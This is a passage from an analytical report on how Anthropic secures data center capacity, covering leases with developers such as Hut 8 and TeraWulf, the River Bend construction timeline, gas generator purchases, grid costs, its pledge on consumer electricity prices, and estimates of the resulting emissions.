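The layout of a data hall depends on its chips, so Global Data Center Hub is too optimistic in arguing that a building leased today can house whichever chips arrive when it is finished. A hall designed for TPUs could probably take Nvidia systems after some rebuilding, which would require time and money. Anthropic can keep its choice of chips open by paying for extra cooling and power capacity at the start, or it can commit to a chip family early and lose some of the benefit of waiting.

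Some observers see the mixture as a deliberate strategy. Converge Digest describes an intentional use of many providers, and an analyst quoted by CIO Dive called Anthropic's chip deal with Google and Broadcom a sign of "capacity diversification and resiliency". A shortage of computing power is probably at least as important a reason. A company that never has enough will take good chips from anyone who can deliver them, so it could end up with much the same mixture without planning to.

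### What control costs

Controlling its own data centers also makes Anthropic responsible for the equipment in them. It has to arrange about $10 billion of computers for the Kentucky site alone. It can spread the cost by leasing them through companies that borrow to buy the chips, but it still owes the payments if the chips turn out to be slow, unreliable or quickly outdated. A cloud provider replaces broken machines for its customers and carries more of the risk that the machines lose value.

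A dedicated building can also be late, and the tenant then has no substitute. Data Center Frontier warns that TeraWulf still has to obtain transformers, switchgear, chillers and backup generators on a schedule with little room for delay. Anthropic doesn't pay rent on halls that TeraWulf hasn't delivered, but it loses the computing. At Nscale's price, 401 megawatts of computing is worth about $545 million a month. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that this is why Anthropic is pressing its partners to open sites faster.

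If a building is delayed, a large cloud provider might be able to offer the customer space in another one, but a small provider like Nscale can't. Nscale's campus is also unfinished. Channel Insider expects Anthropic's part of it to start by late 2027, a little earlier than Nscale's own date of early 2028. So the risk of delay is a good reason to rent from Amazon or Google but a weak reason to rent from Nscale.

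Long contracts also make it harder to change course. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's customers can mostly leave when they like, while its own commitments continue. Some of its power and data center contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise every year and are due whether or not Anthropic uses the computing capacity. If models become much more efficient, or demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, it could be left with buildings it doesn't need.

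The SpaceX agreement is at the other extreme. If Anthropic left, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, at $1.25 billion a month. Leaving the Kentucky lease early could cost it most of $19 billion, unless it found another tenant or negotiated an exit.

But cloud rental is often inflexible too. 董 reports that Anthropic has committed about $200 billion to Google over five years. The Nscale contract is much shorter than the Kentucky lease but commits Anthropic to $98 million per megawatt, compared with $47 million in Kentucky. Adding TeraWulf's estimate for the computers brings the Kentucky total to only about $72 million per megawatt. A lease commits Anthropic to less money over a longer time, and Anthropic can decide every few years whether to refill the building with new chips.

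Whether leasing makes sense therefore depends mainly on whether Anthropic can keep the buildings busy. For computing that it is almost certain to need, leasing a building and installing its own chips looks considerably cheaper than renting computers. For demand that may disappear, a rental with a short notice period is worth a high price. Using both makes sense, and Anthropic's leased capacity will probably stay far below its cloud capacity for the foreseeable future.

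### OpenAI's move toward leasing

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle that planned to invest $500 billion in data centers. Anthropic had no comparable plan at the time.

Stargate never became the builder and owner of data centers that its announcement had promised. At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings and Oracle supplied the computers to OpenAI, an arrangement closer to a cloud rental. 董 reports that the joint venture's plan stalled and that OpenAI then shelved its near-term plans to build its own data centers. OpenAI instead looked for data centers it could lease and control, and by June 2026 it was negotiating for the 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio.

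Both companies wanted more control than a cloud customer has, and neither could easily pay for buildings on this scale. OpenAI's retreat is some evidence that Anthropic was right not to start with ownership. But it is only one case, and a joint venture can stall because the partners disagree, even if the idea is good.

The two companies did spread their risks differently. OpenAI was discussing a single campus of 10 gigawatts, as much as Anthropic's whole goal. Anthropic's preliminary leases of June 2026 covered a little over 1 gigawatt at a dozen or more sites, so the average site was probably below 100 megawatts. A single campus needs only one negotiation with a landlord and can put a huge number of chips close together, which helps with training, but one failed grid connection or local dispute could delay all of it. With a dozen sites, Anthropic could lose one and continue with the rest,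 although its staff would have to examine and supervise every site and negotiate every lease.

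## From a letter of intent to a working data center

The letters of intent Anthropic signed in the first half of 2026 were an early step. Before a site can run Claude, somebody has to check the land, sign a lease, put up a building, connect it to electricity, and install and test the chips. A project can fail or be delayed for months at any of these stages.

The River Bend campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana, is a useful example because its developer, Hut 8, has described the construction in detail. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that now develops data centers, owns the campus. Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPUs, according to Parekh. Anthropic will use the campus but won't be Hut 8's tenant. Google guarantees the rent, and the first computers should start running in the second quarter of 2027.

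| Step | Sign that a project has passed it | River Bend |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | Land purchase, or talks with a utility | Complete by January 2025 |
| Letter of intent | Usually none | Not public |
| Checks on title, power and permits | Local approval, permits, utility agreement | Parish approval in January 2025 |
| Signed lease | Landlord's announcement or securities filing | Announced 17 December 2025 |
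| Construction | Foundations and steel | Steel from early June 2026 |
| Connection to power | Utility switches on the substation | Substation steel from mid-July 2026 |
| Chips and testing | Deliveries of computers | Still to come |
| First use | Rent in the landlord's accounts | Planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

### Finding a site and signing a letter

Most of the search happens before Anthropic is involved. In the notes to its third-quarter 2025 results, Hut 8 (2025) says it starts with utilities and landowners, to find out how much power is available and what infrastructure is already in place. On an August 2026 earnings call, Hut 8 (2026) said its work starts with power, followed by control of the land and a grid connection, then a tenant, then financing and construction.

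Developers quickly rule out a site if the utility would need years to supply it with power or the owner won't sell. Outsiders rarely notice the site search because developers often buy land, or the option to buy it, through companies with unfamiliar names.

This order of work helps explain how Anthropic could sign more than a dozen letters within a few months. It was probably choosing among sites that developers had already prepared. River Bend had its local approval eleven months before Hut 8 announced a tenant.

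A letter of intent normally sets out the size of the site, the rent and the delivery date. It may bar the developer from negotiating with other tenants for a while, but it doesn't require either side to sign a lease. Anthropic's letters gave it time to examine the developers and their sites, and 董 notes that Anthropic could still drop some or all of the projects. Talks can also fail over the rent, or because the developer's lenders want a stronger guarantee than a young company can give.

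The June letters became public only because people who knew about the plans described them to The Information. When other reporters asked, Google declined to comment on rumors and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to the San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. The account is still credible because Anthropic soon began signing leases of the kind it described.

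Some of the letters of intent have probably become leases. TeraWulf announced its Kentucky lease less than a month after the story, which is hardly enough time to negotiate such a large contract from scratch. The Riot Platforms deal followed in August. At the average rent per megawatt in Kentucky, Riot's $455 million a year would pay for about 190 megawatts. If both deals began as letters of intent, they account for about 590 megawatts, or more than half of the gigawatt reported in June.

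The remaining sites would then average about 40 megawatts each. That is small for an AI data center but not implausible, because Wallstreetcn reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun competing for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. However, neither TeraWulf nor Riot is known to have signed one of the letters, and what happened to the other sites is not public.

### Checking the land, the power and the permits

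After the letter of intent, the tenant's lawyers and engineers look for reasons not to sign the lease. They check that the developer owns or controls the land and that nobody else has a claim to it. For example, a pipeline company may have the right to dig across the site, or another owner may hold the rights to oil and gas beneath it. Engineers also look for wetlands and flood risk.

Power is harder to check. A developer may say a site "has" 300 megawatts when the utility has only agreed to study the request. The tenant needs a written commitment with an amount and a date, and a list of the new lines and transformers the date depends on. It also needs to know which permits are still missing. A data center usually requires zoning approval, building permits and an air permit for its backup generators, and a local council or a court can delay any of them.

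These checks produce more public records than the letter does, because councils vote in public and agencies publish permit applications. Mugglehead, a business news site, reported in 2025 that West Feliciana Parish had approved River Bend that January. The utility, Entergy, was working with Hut 8 to prepare a substation and switchyard on the 611-acre site.

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was in "early talks" to lease up to 1 gigawatt from Stream Data Centers, a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. Anthropic would be the direct tenant, which it is not at River Bend. 杨's *报道：Anthropic洽谈租赁最高1GW数据中心容量，相关投资至少400亿美元* adds that the two sides were still negotiating the capacity and structure of the deal. Building the full gigawatt would cost at least $40 billion, and Anthropic would have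 to raise the money for the chips separately.

A month later, Parekh still said the two companies were in talks, and no signed lease appears to have become public since. The Stream gigawatt should therefore not count as secured.

Stream is a credible partner. It had completed more than 20 campuses and had more than 4 gigawatts in development by the time Apollo bought its stake in November 2025, although such totals often include sites without a firm date for power. Stream has since bought two sites where Plug Power had failed to establish hydrogen production. Making hydrogen from water takes a lot of electricity, so these sites come with valuable claims to grid power. Before signing, Anthropic would need to know whether the utility will let a data center take over those claims, and how soon.

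### What a signed lease settles

A lease turns these intentions into obligations. The landlord must deliver a building that meets agreed specifications by an agreed date, and the tenant must pay once the landlord does. Publicly traded landlords such as Hut 8 and TeraWulf have to disclose leases this important to their business, so theirs are easy to confirm, but private developers can keep theirs confidential.

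At River Bend, Fluidstack signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease, according to the 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. That is about $1.9 million per megawatt per year, compared with $2.4 million in Kentucky. Rents may have risen in the seven months between the two deals. Google's guarantee should also have lowered Fluidstack's rent, since it made the lease safer for Hut 8's lenders.

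The announcement also shows how a firm lease can look much larger than it is. Hut 8 (2025) said it would develop "at least" 245 megawatts and "up to" 2,295 megawatts for Anthropic, but those figures combine three different kinds of agreement:

- Fluidstack's lease covers 245 megawatts of usable compute power, for which the site needs 330 megawatts from the grid.
- The tenant has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 megawatts more at River Bend. Hut 8 has to offer it that space before looking for another tenant, but only if the site gets more power.
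- Hut 8 and Anthropic "may" examine and develop up to 1,050 megawatts at other sites.

Only the first item, about a tenth of the maximum, is a commitment. The third item may already have lost much of its value. In December 2025, Hut 8 had 1,230 megawatts under development at sites other than River Bend. It has since leased all of Beacon Point, its 1-gigawatt campus in Texas, to what it calls "a different customer". Unless Hut 8 has added many sites, little of that pipeline is left for Anthropic.

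A project can still fail after the lease is signed. The landlord has to borrow most of the construction cost, and lenders do their own checks on the tenant, the builder and the schedule. Hut 8 secured this financing within about four months of signing its lease, when it sold $3.25 billion of bonds for River Bend. A tenant can also often cancel if the building is very late.

Anthropic also waits a long time between signing a lease and using the data center. By 30 June 2026, before the Kentucky lease, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub found in the S-1. Counting signed contracts as working capacity therefore greatly overestimates how much computing Anthropic has.

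### Putting up the building and connecting it

Hut 8 hired the engineering company Jacobs to design and build River Bend under a single contract, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated it for Hut 8. This arrangement saves time because the builder can start on the foundations before the engineers finish the rest of the design. It also makes one company responsible if the design and the building don't match.

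By August 2026, crews had been putting up steel for about two months and were starting to pour the concrete floors. They expected to finish the foundations by the end of that month. Until then, many crews had to wait for one another, but afterward they would be able to work on several parts of the building at once. Biz New Orleans' *Hut 8 Signs $7B Lease for River Bend Data Center* gives an estimate of about 1,000 construction workers at the peak.

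Electrical and cooling equipment is usually the next bottleneck. Vertiv, which is supplying River Bend, now assembles power equipment, batteries, cooling and fire protection into large units in a factory and ships them to the site. Parekh reports that this typically halves installation time. But it doesn't help if a transformer is missing, and a shortage of electricians could also slow the work.

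Steel and foundations are much better evidence of progress than ceremonies. Hut 8 broke ground at River Bend in 2025, according to Mugglehead. It held another groundbreaking with Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, on 5 October 2026, four months after steel started going up. Someone who dated the project from that ceremony would underestimate its progress by more than a year.

The building also needs a live connection to the grid. Hut 8's crews began raising the steel for the substation in mid-July. Entergy, the utility, then has to complete its own part, and engineers have to test the switches that cut the power when something goes wrong. Entergy can turn the supply on only after those tests. If this step is late, a finished building can stand empty for months, because its backup generators are not meant to run it continuously. Photographs of a completed roof therefore don't prove much. The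 best outside sign of a live connection is a statement from the utility or landlord that the substation is "energized".

### Chips, tests and first use

Engineers test a data center before they install the expensive chips. They bring in large electric heaters that draw as much power as the computers will and give off the same heat. They then cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over, and switch off pumps to see whether the cooling is still adequate. Fixing a serious fault at this point can require reopening walls or replacing equipment.

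Next, technicians install the computers. They connect each rack to power, coolant and the network, then check for leaks, bad cables and chips that fail early. If the site will train models, testing thousands of chips together is essential, because one slow machine can hold up all the others. Late chips can stop the project at this stage even if the building is ready. At River Bend that risk falls largely on Anthropic, which has to supply the chips.

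A campus opens in stages. S&P Global (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for River Bend's "initial data-hall delivery", so most of the 245 megawatts could arrive later. A delivered hall may also need weeks of work before customers can use it.

The landlord's accounts are a good check on what has opened, because rent normally begins around when the tenant takes over the space. Analysts cited by S&P Global expected Hut 8's revenue from digital infrastructure to rise from $5 million in 2026 to $239 million in 2027. Half a year of full rent at River Bend would be about $233 million. If Hut 8 reports far less than that for 2027, its halls have probably opened late.

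The process takes a long time even when it goes well. River Bend will need 16 to 18 months from the lease announcement to the first hall, and TeraWulf expects to take 12 to 18 months in Kentucky. At that pace, if Anthropic signed a lease with Stream in early 2027, it would get its first computing capacity in 2028, unless Stream had already started building.

Renting computers that are already running is much faster than waiting for a new data center. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in 2026, it expected more than 300 megawatts within about 30 days, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*. River Bend will take more than two years after parish approval to provide less capacity than that. This difference in speed is a good reason for Anthropic to keep paying for cloud capacity while its leased buildings are being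 built.

### The Texas and New York sites

In November 2025, Anthropic promised that its Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York would come online throughout 2026. By early December 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, it had only partly kept that promise.

The best evidence of progress is the first Anthropic Direct facility, which had opened by the time of the S-1 and is probably one of these sites. But Anthropic promised more than one. If several had opened by late October, it would have had good reason to tell investors, although it may have kept the details private for security or commercial reasons.

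The schedule also suggests that much of the program will open after 2026. In June, Converge Digest described the campuses as breaking ground throughout the year. River Bend needs about a year to get from its first steel to its first data hall, so a campus that broke ground in mid-2026 would normally open in 2027. The sites most likely to open on time were those where a developer had started work before Anthropic's announcement.

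Cipher's projects may be among them. Converge Digest connects the program with a $1.4 billion guarantee for a lease at Cipher. It attributes the guarantee to Anthropic, but Google is the more likely guarantor, since it backed Fluidstack's leases elsewhere and Anthropic was seeking guarantees for its own rent.

When TeraWulf signed the Kentucky lease in July 2026, it also left a joint venture with Fluidstack, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). This was probably the venture behind the Abernathy campus in Texas. A change of owner doesn't necessarily delay construction, and Fluidstack may simply have wanted full control of the campus.

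### Why bitcoin miners have useful sites

Hut 8, TeraWulf, Cipher and Riot mined bitcoin before they began building for AI companies. Parekh adds another miner, IREN, which has a multiyear deal with Anthropic that neither company had announced by mid-October.

Bitcoin miners earn money by running simple computers around the clock, and electricity is their main operating cost. They spent years looking for cheap power in places large cloud companies had ignored, and obtained grid connections of hundreds of megawatts there, which AI companies now want.

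Remote sites were less attractive to AI companies at first. Hut 8 planned Beacon Point with bitcoin in mind because it wasn't sure the location would suit AI. As demand grew, location became "more of a preference rather than a requirement", according to Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, and the company leased the site for AI instead.

The mining buildings are worth much less. A miner can use a simple shed with fans and switch its machines off when electricity is expensive. AI computers need much more than that, so the developer usually has to put up a new building. Hut 8 built River Bend on undeveloped land, using the experience it had gained from mining in finding power and dealing with utilities.

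A deal that Hut 8 announced on 1 December 2026 suggests how valuable an existing power connection is. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* reports that an unnamed developer of advanced AI models leased a site with about 200 megawatts of power already connected, for $7.2 billion over 18 years. There is no evidence that the tenant is Anthropic, though it could be. Hut 8 aims to finish the build-out in the second quarter of 2027, at most seven months after the announcement.

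The tenant will pay an average of $2 million a year for each megawatt of grid power, compared with $1.4 million at River Bend. Part of the difference comes from yearly increases over a longer lease, and rents may have risen generally. But a tenant would also pay more to open a year sooner. Hut 8 may find more sites like this, since about 700 megawatts of its infrastructure still served its bitcoin affiliate in August.

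Miners have not been building AI data centers for long. Hut 8's head of investor relations acknowledged on the August call that the company had never delivered projects this large, on this kind of schedule, for such demanding customers. The December project will also be the first that Hut 8 builds itself, without a contractor like Jacobs in charge, so its seven-month target deserves some skepticism.

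### Delays and local politics

River Bend's opening date has moved several times. In 2025, Hut 8 planned to complete the first of two buildings by the end of that year and the second by the end of 2026. By November 2025, Genoot gave late 2026 as the target for operations, according to a summary by TodayOnChain. A month later, Anthropic's head of compute, James Bradbury, expected the capacity "by early 2027". The target is now the second quarter of 2027.

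The largest delay came before the lease, so the lack of a tenant is a more likely cause than trouble on the building site. Hut 8's shares fell by as much as 13 percent in November 2025 when it reported its results without naming a tenant. Finishing a building before knowing which chips had to fit inside would have been risky. Since the lease, the date has slipped by a few months at most. Louisiana Economic Development's announcement of the project, *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, already gives the second quarter of 2027.

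Local government has helped River Bend. The parish president, Kenny Havard, called it "a once-in-a-generation project" and expects it to bring the parish $90 million a year, or around $6,000 for each of the parish's roughly 15,000 residents. The finished campus should create only about 75 direct jobs. A larger county with more employers would have less reason to welcome a data center, and its residents might object more strongly to the noise, traffic or power demand.

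State politics can matter too. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC* that a company tied to Hut 8 gave money to a political committee affiliated with Landry just over three months before the October ceremony. The parish's approval and the lease both came much earlier, so the donation can't explain them. But Hut 8 still hopes to add up to 1,000 megawatts at River Bend, and it will need public officials' support to do so.

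In August, Hut 8 (2026) responded to a directive from Texas Governor Greg Abbott by affirming its "commitment to responsible data center development." Texas matters to Anthropic because of the Fluidstack program, but there is no sign that the directive has stopped any of its sites.

No local government is known to have refused a site that Anthropic had publicly announced. This is weaker evidence of public support than it seems, because developers usually seek approval before they name a tenant. If a council turned down one of the sites covered by the June letters, Anthropic could drop it without the public learning of its interest.

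## Getting the electricity, and who bears the cost

River Bend and the Kentucky campus will buy electricity from the public grid, while Monarch will run on gas generators at the site. Both approaches require expensive new equipment, and nearby households can end up paying some of the cost through their electricity bills.

### Waiting for the grid or for generators

Even a well-prepared site like River Bend can wait about two years for the utility to build its lines and substation, and a site far from a high-voltage line can wait much longer. Anthropic told investors that demand for electricity has grown faster than generating capacity and transmission networks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

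On-site power can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection, but it is practical only under some states' rules. The developer also needs an air permit, a gas pipeline and generators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the wait for generators at six years, so a company that orders them today could wait as long as it would for the grid. On-site power is much faster for a company that can take over somebody else's earlier order, as Anthropic did.

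### The purchase of 1.7 gigawatts of generators

In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators made by Caterpillar. The Financial Times first reported the deal in November. According to Stan's summary of that report, OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, had ordered the generators about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then decided to take over the orders and the installation work. It did not buy OnePWR or take on its staff.

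The Financial Times got the 1.7 gigawatt figure from one person with knowledge of the deal, and both companies declined to comment. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites some independent support, a notice from the investment bank Piper Sandler, which advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale of its power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab". The notice confirms the seller and the price, but Anthropic's name and the capacity come from the newspaper.

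The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt ($3.4 billion divided by 1.7 million kilowatts), including at least some of the engineering and construction. A new buyer might have to pay more, because OnePWR placed its orders before the recent rise in prices, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026). But Anthropic may still owe Caterpillar money beyond the $3.4 billion, which would make the real price higher.

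At Monarch's ratio of 1.6 watts of generation to each watt of computing, which includes spare generators, 1.7 gigawatts of generation would support about 1.06 gigawatts of computing. The generators would cost $3.2 billion per gigawatt of computing, about 6 percent of what Monarch costs to build. A gigawatt of computing rents for about $1.3 billion a month, so the generators would be worth buying if they let a site open two and a half months sooner.

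The electricity would probably cost somewhat more than grid power. If Anthropic spreads the $2,000 over 20 years at 8 percent interest and runs the generators at 75 percent capacity, the equipment costs $31 per megawatt-hour. Gas adds about $36 if it costs $4 per million British thermal units, and maintenance adds perhaps $10. The total is $77, compared with the $60 assumed earlier for grid electricity.

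Hong expects the generators to become available within two years. Anthropic hasn't disclosed where it will use them, and it may install them at sites its landlords own. Even so, the purchase is a large exception to its usual practice of leaving ownership to others. The $3.4 billion price is seven times what it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

### Keeping a private power plant running

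The grid is usually reliable because hundreds of power plants supply it, so the others can make up for one that fails. A data center with its own plant needs its own backup. Many small generators are safer than a few large ones because each failure takes away less power. Caterpillar makes both piston engines and turbines. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's machines as turbines, while other reports call them generators. If they are piston engines of 2.5 megawatts each, a common size for Caterpillar's large ones, Anthropic will have nearly 700 to maintain.

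The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) lists better resilience as an advantage of on-site power. But Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*, an October 2026 newsletter, reports that large power providers and construction firms have been getting calls from data center developers whose gas turbines have broken down and who lack the expertise to fix them. These are anecdotes without numbers, but the problem could easily affect Anthropic, which acquired OnePWR's orders without its employees and will need to hire or contract people to run the machines.

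Gas generators also fail if their fuel supply stops. Some of Anthropic's planned data centers will depend on dedicated gas plants, and Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) concludes that the company worries less about the gas itself than about pipeline capacity. In the S-1, as Hong quotes it, Anthropic expects "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity". Developers will concentrate in states that allow on-site generation and compete for gas from the same pipelines. Cold weather makes this worse because homes need more gas for heating while the power plants need it too.

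A site can open on gas generators, connect to the grid when the utility is ready, and keep the generators as backup. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate project to do something similar in Texas, relying more on the state's wind power as its grid connection grows. It also warns that companies may abandon such plans.

### Cutting demand at peak hours

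A data center can also connect to the grid sooner by promising to use less power when demand is highest. Utilities have to build enough power plants and lines for those few hours a year, typically on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. The rest of the time, much of that equipment has spare capacity.

Suppose a region can supply 10,000 megawatts and its existing customers use 9,800 at the peak. A 400-megawatt data center would push the peak 200 megawatts above the limit, so the utility would make it wait for a new power plant. If the data center agrees to halve its demand whenever the grid is near its limit, the utility can connect it without building the plant first. The same reasoning applies to a power line or substation that is overloaded for only a few hours a year.

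The data center can meet its promise by pausing a training run, sending customers' requests to another site or switching to batteries and generators. If it instead shut down half its computers for 100 hours a year, it would lose about $37 million worth of computing at Nscale's rental price. Opening one month earlier would gain it about $540 million worth, so the promise is worth making if it speeds up the connection by even a month. But Anthropic would seldom cut back just because electricity was expensive, since an hour of computing is worth about $1,900 per megawatt and the electricity normally costs around $60.

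Anthropic says it is investing in systems to cut its data centers' demand at peak times, but it has not published how much demand they could cut or for how long. Cutting peak demand doesn't help if the utility is waiting for a transformer, or if a line is full for most of the year. A site that switches to gas engines on hot afternoons relieves the grid but adds to air pollution when smog is often at its worst.

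Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* argues for going further. In 2024, this energy policy think tank proposed combining flexible demand with clean energy, better transmission technology and efficiency, so that utilities wouldn't need to rush to build fossil fuel plants. The think tank now acknowledges that the industry has mostly taken a different approach.

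### Contracts that last 20 years

Anthropic's landlords and power suppliers want long commitments before they build, which is why the contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. If payments rose 2 percent a year, for example, the payment in the twentieth year would be 46 percent higher than in the first.

The contracts also contain take-or-pay terms, which oblige Anthropic to pay even for computing it doesn't use. Global Data Center Hub found in the S-1 that at some planned sites with their own gas plants, the supplier buys the gas and passes the cost on to Anthropic, with no cap. EconoTimes notes that the S-1 does not connect these terms to the OnePWR deal, so they probably apply to other sites, where a partner owns the power plant.

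Exponent lists "cost certainty" as another advantage of on-site power, but Anthropic's contracts give that certainty mainly to its suppliers. If the 1.7 gigawatts of generators ran on such terms, each $1 increase in the price of gas would cost Anthropic about $100 million a year. A doubling from $4 to $8 would cost $400 million, which is a lot for electricity but only about 2 percent of the cost of renting the computers the generators could power. Anthropic can absorb this risk more easily than a small power company, which would charge extra for taking it on.

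The 20-year term is a greater risk. As Global Data Center Hub points out, the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips, and lenders to a gas plant depend on Anthropic being able to pay for the full term. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owner could move some types of generators to another site, or sell electricity to the grid if the plant had a connection, so Global Data Center Hub slightly overstates the risk in suggesting that lenders have nothing to fall back on. But lenders would probably lose money on the pipework, foundations and electrical equipment built for that one site.

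Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract for one of its landlords, a US colocation provider (a company that rents out space in its data centers). If the provider doesn't pay for its electricity, its supplier can claim the money from Anthropic. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 400-megawatt site would cost about $210 million a year, so the guarantee could cover more than two years of such a site's bills. Google provides similar guarantees that help Anthropic's landlords borrow.

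### The promise to electricity customers

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumer electricity prices that its data centers cause. New data centers can raise other people's bills in two ways. Utilities build lines and substations for them and may spread the cost over all customers. In seven states in the PJM grid region, customers are covering $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. A data center also adds to demand, which pushes up the market price everyone pays.

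Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly charges on its own electricity. It will also try to bring enough new generation online to match its demand. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". Any customer has to pay for the electricity it uses, but Anthropic also offered to pay for its effect on other customers. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) describes the promise more loosely, as covering the full cost of the data centers' electricity.

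The promise applies fully only to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work, such as the Fluidstack sites. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic is only "exploring further ways" to address the effects. The full promise therefore doesn't cover the SpaceX computers or much of the cloud capacity Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Most of Anthropic's computing in 2026 seems to fall outside it, although the share covered should grow as the dedicated sites open.

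### Measuring a price increase

The cost of grid upgrades is fairly easy to check. The utility knows what a new substation costs, and state regulators, who approve electricity rates, can see whether Anthropic is paying for it. They will still have to decide how to split the cost of a line that also serves other customers.

The effect on market prices is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center. Grid operators generally call on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive one they need sets the price for all of them. An expert would have to simulate this process with and without the data center. The difference in price, multiplied by the electricity other customers buy, gives an estimate of what Anthropic owes.

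Even a small difference in price is expensive. Suppose the other customers in a region use 10,000 megawatts on average, and a 400-megawatt data center raises the market price from $40 to $41 per megawatt-hour. Those customers would eventually pay about $88 million a year more, while the data center's own electricity would cost about $144 million. If "consumers" means only households, which use a little over a third of US electricity, Anthropic would owe perhaps $33 million. An error of 50 cents in the simulated price would change the $88 million and $33 million figures by half.

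Each company's share of a price increase is even harder to work out when several data centers open together. The first may fit within the existing supply while the fifth requires an expensive old plant to run, so each share depends on the order in which the experts count the data centers. Simply comparing prices over time doesn't solve this. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis from September 2025, which found that wholesale electricity near data centers cost up to 267 percent more than five years earlier. But the pandemic had pushed prices unusually low in 2020, and fuel costs have changed since then, so data centers caused only part of that increase.

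Anthropic has not said clearly how its promise would be checked. It did not name the outside experts, publish a method or explain how the money would reach customers. When it made the promise, it gave no details of agreements with energy companies, according to a report excerpted in Feedbagel's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity infrastructure costs to protect consumers*. Anthropic repeated the commitment in the S-1, which gives investors a reason to watch whether it follows through, but a household with a higher bill has no obvious way to make a claim. For a check to be credible, Anthropic would have to publish its calculations for each site and let an independent body, such as a state regulator or the monitor of a regional electricity market, repeat them.

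NBC News quoted Amodei as saying that building AI responsibly "can't stop at the technology" and has to include the infrastructure behind it. SiliconANGLE (2026) called the promise commendable but thought political pressure had probably influenced it. OpenAI and Microsoft had already made similar commitments, and Senator Chris Van Hollen and other Democrats had proposed making AI companies pay for any increase in electricity prices. In New York, one of the two states in Anthropic's Fluidstack program, state senators had introduced a bill to temporarily halt new data center permits. The White House was also drafting an agreement with large technology companies on infrastructure costs. This pressure makes Anthropic more likely to keep its promise, since breaking it would invite stricter laws.

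Generating power from gas on site is a convenient way to protect electricity customers, because a site off the grid needs no grid upgrades and doesn't add to demand for the grid's electricity. It may still raise the price of gas, which also heats homes and fuels power plants, and Anthropic has made no promise about gas bills. It also increases carbon dioxide emissions, which were the subject of most of the criticism when Anthropic listed on the stock market.

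### How much carbon dioxide

In November 2026, the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns on the environmental effects of data centers, estimated that Anthropic's electricity use could cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028. Its middle case is 32 million tonnes, about 2 percent of US power sector emissions in 2025.

The group began with the 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracts that it could match to particular sites. It worked out how much of the sites' power would come from on-site gas (about a quarter) and which grid power plants would run more to supply the rest. It concluded that gas would provide about 87 percent of the electricity in 2028 and coal 11 percent. Each megawatt-hour would cause about 0.48 tonnes of emissions on average, at least 35 percent more than the US grid average. The group multiplied this rate by the sites' electricity use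 to get total emissions.

The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how much power the sites will draw on average. Each gigawatt running all year adds about 4.2 million tonnes, so the low estimate implies an average of about 4 gigawatts, the middle case 7.6 and the high estimate about 9. The middle case is quite demanding because it requires Anthropic's sites to draw 80 percent of the highest contracted figure throughout 2028, even though Monarch opens only early that year and campuses usually open in stages. An average of 5 gigawatts seems at least as likely and would bring the total down to 21 million tonnes. But delays would only postpone the emissions, so the middle case may be a better estimate for 2029.

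The other important assumption is that fossil fuel plants will meet nearly all the new demand on the grid. This is reasonable in the short term, because wind, solar and nuclear plants already produce about as much as they can. When a data center switches on, a gas or coal plant has to burn more. But utilities know about data centers years ahead and build new plants for them. Some of those will be solar or wind farms, so part of the extra supply could be clean by 2028.

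| Assumption | Emissions in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Better Data Center Project's middle case | 32 million tonnes |
| Average use of 5 gigawatts instead of 7.6 | 21 million tonnes |
| Grid electricity at the US average | 26 million tonnes |
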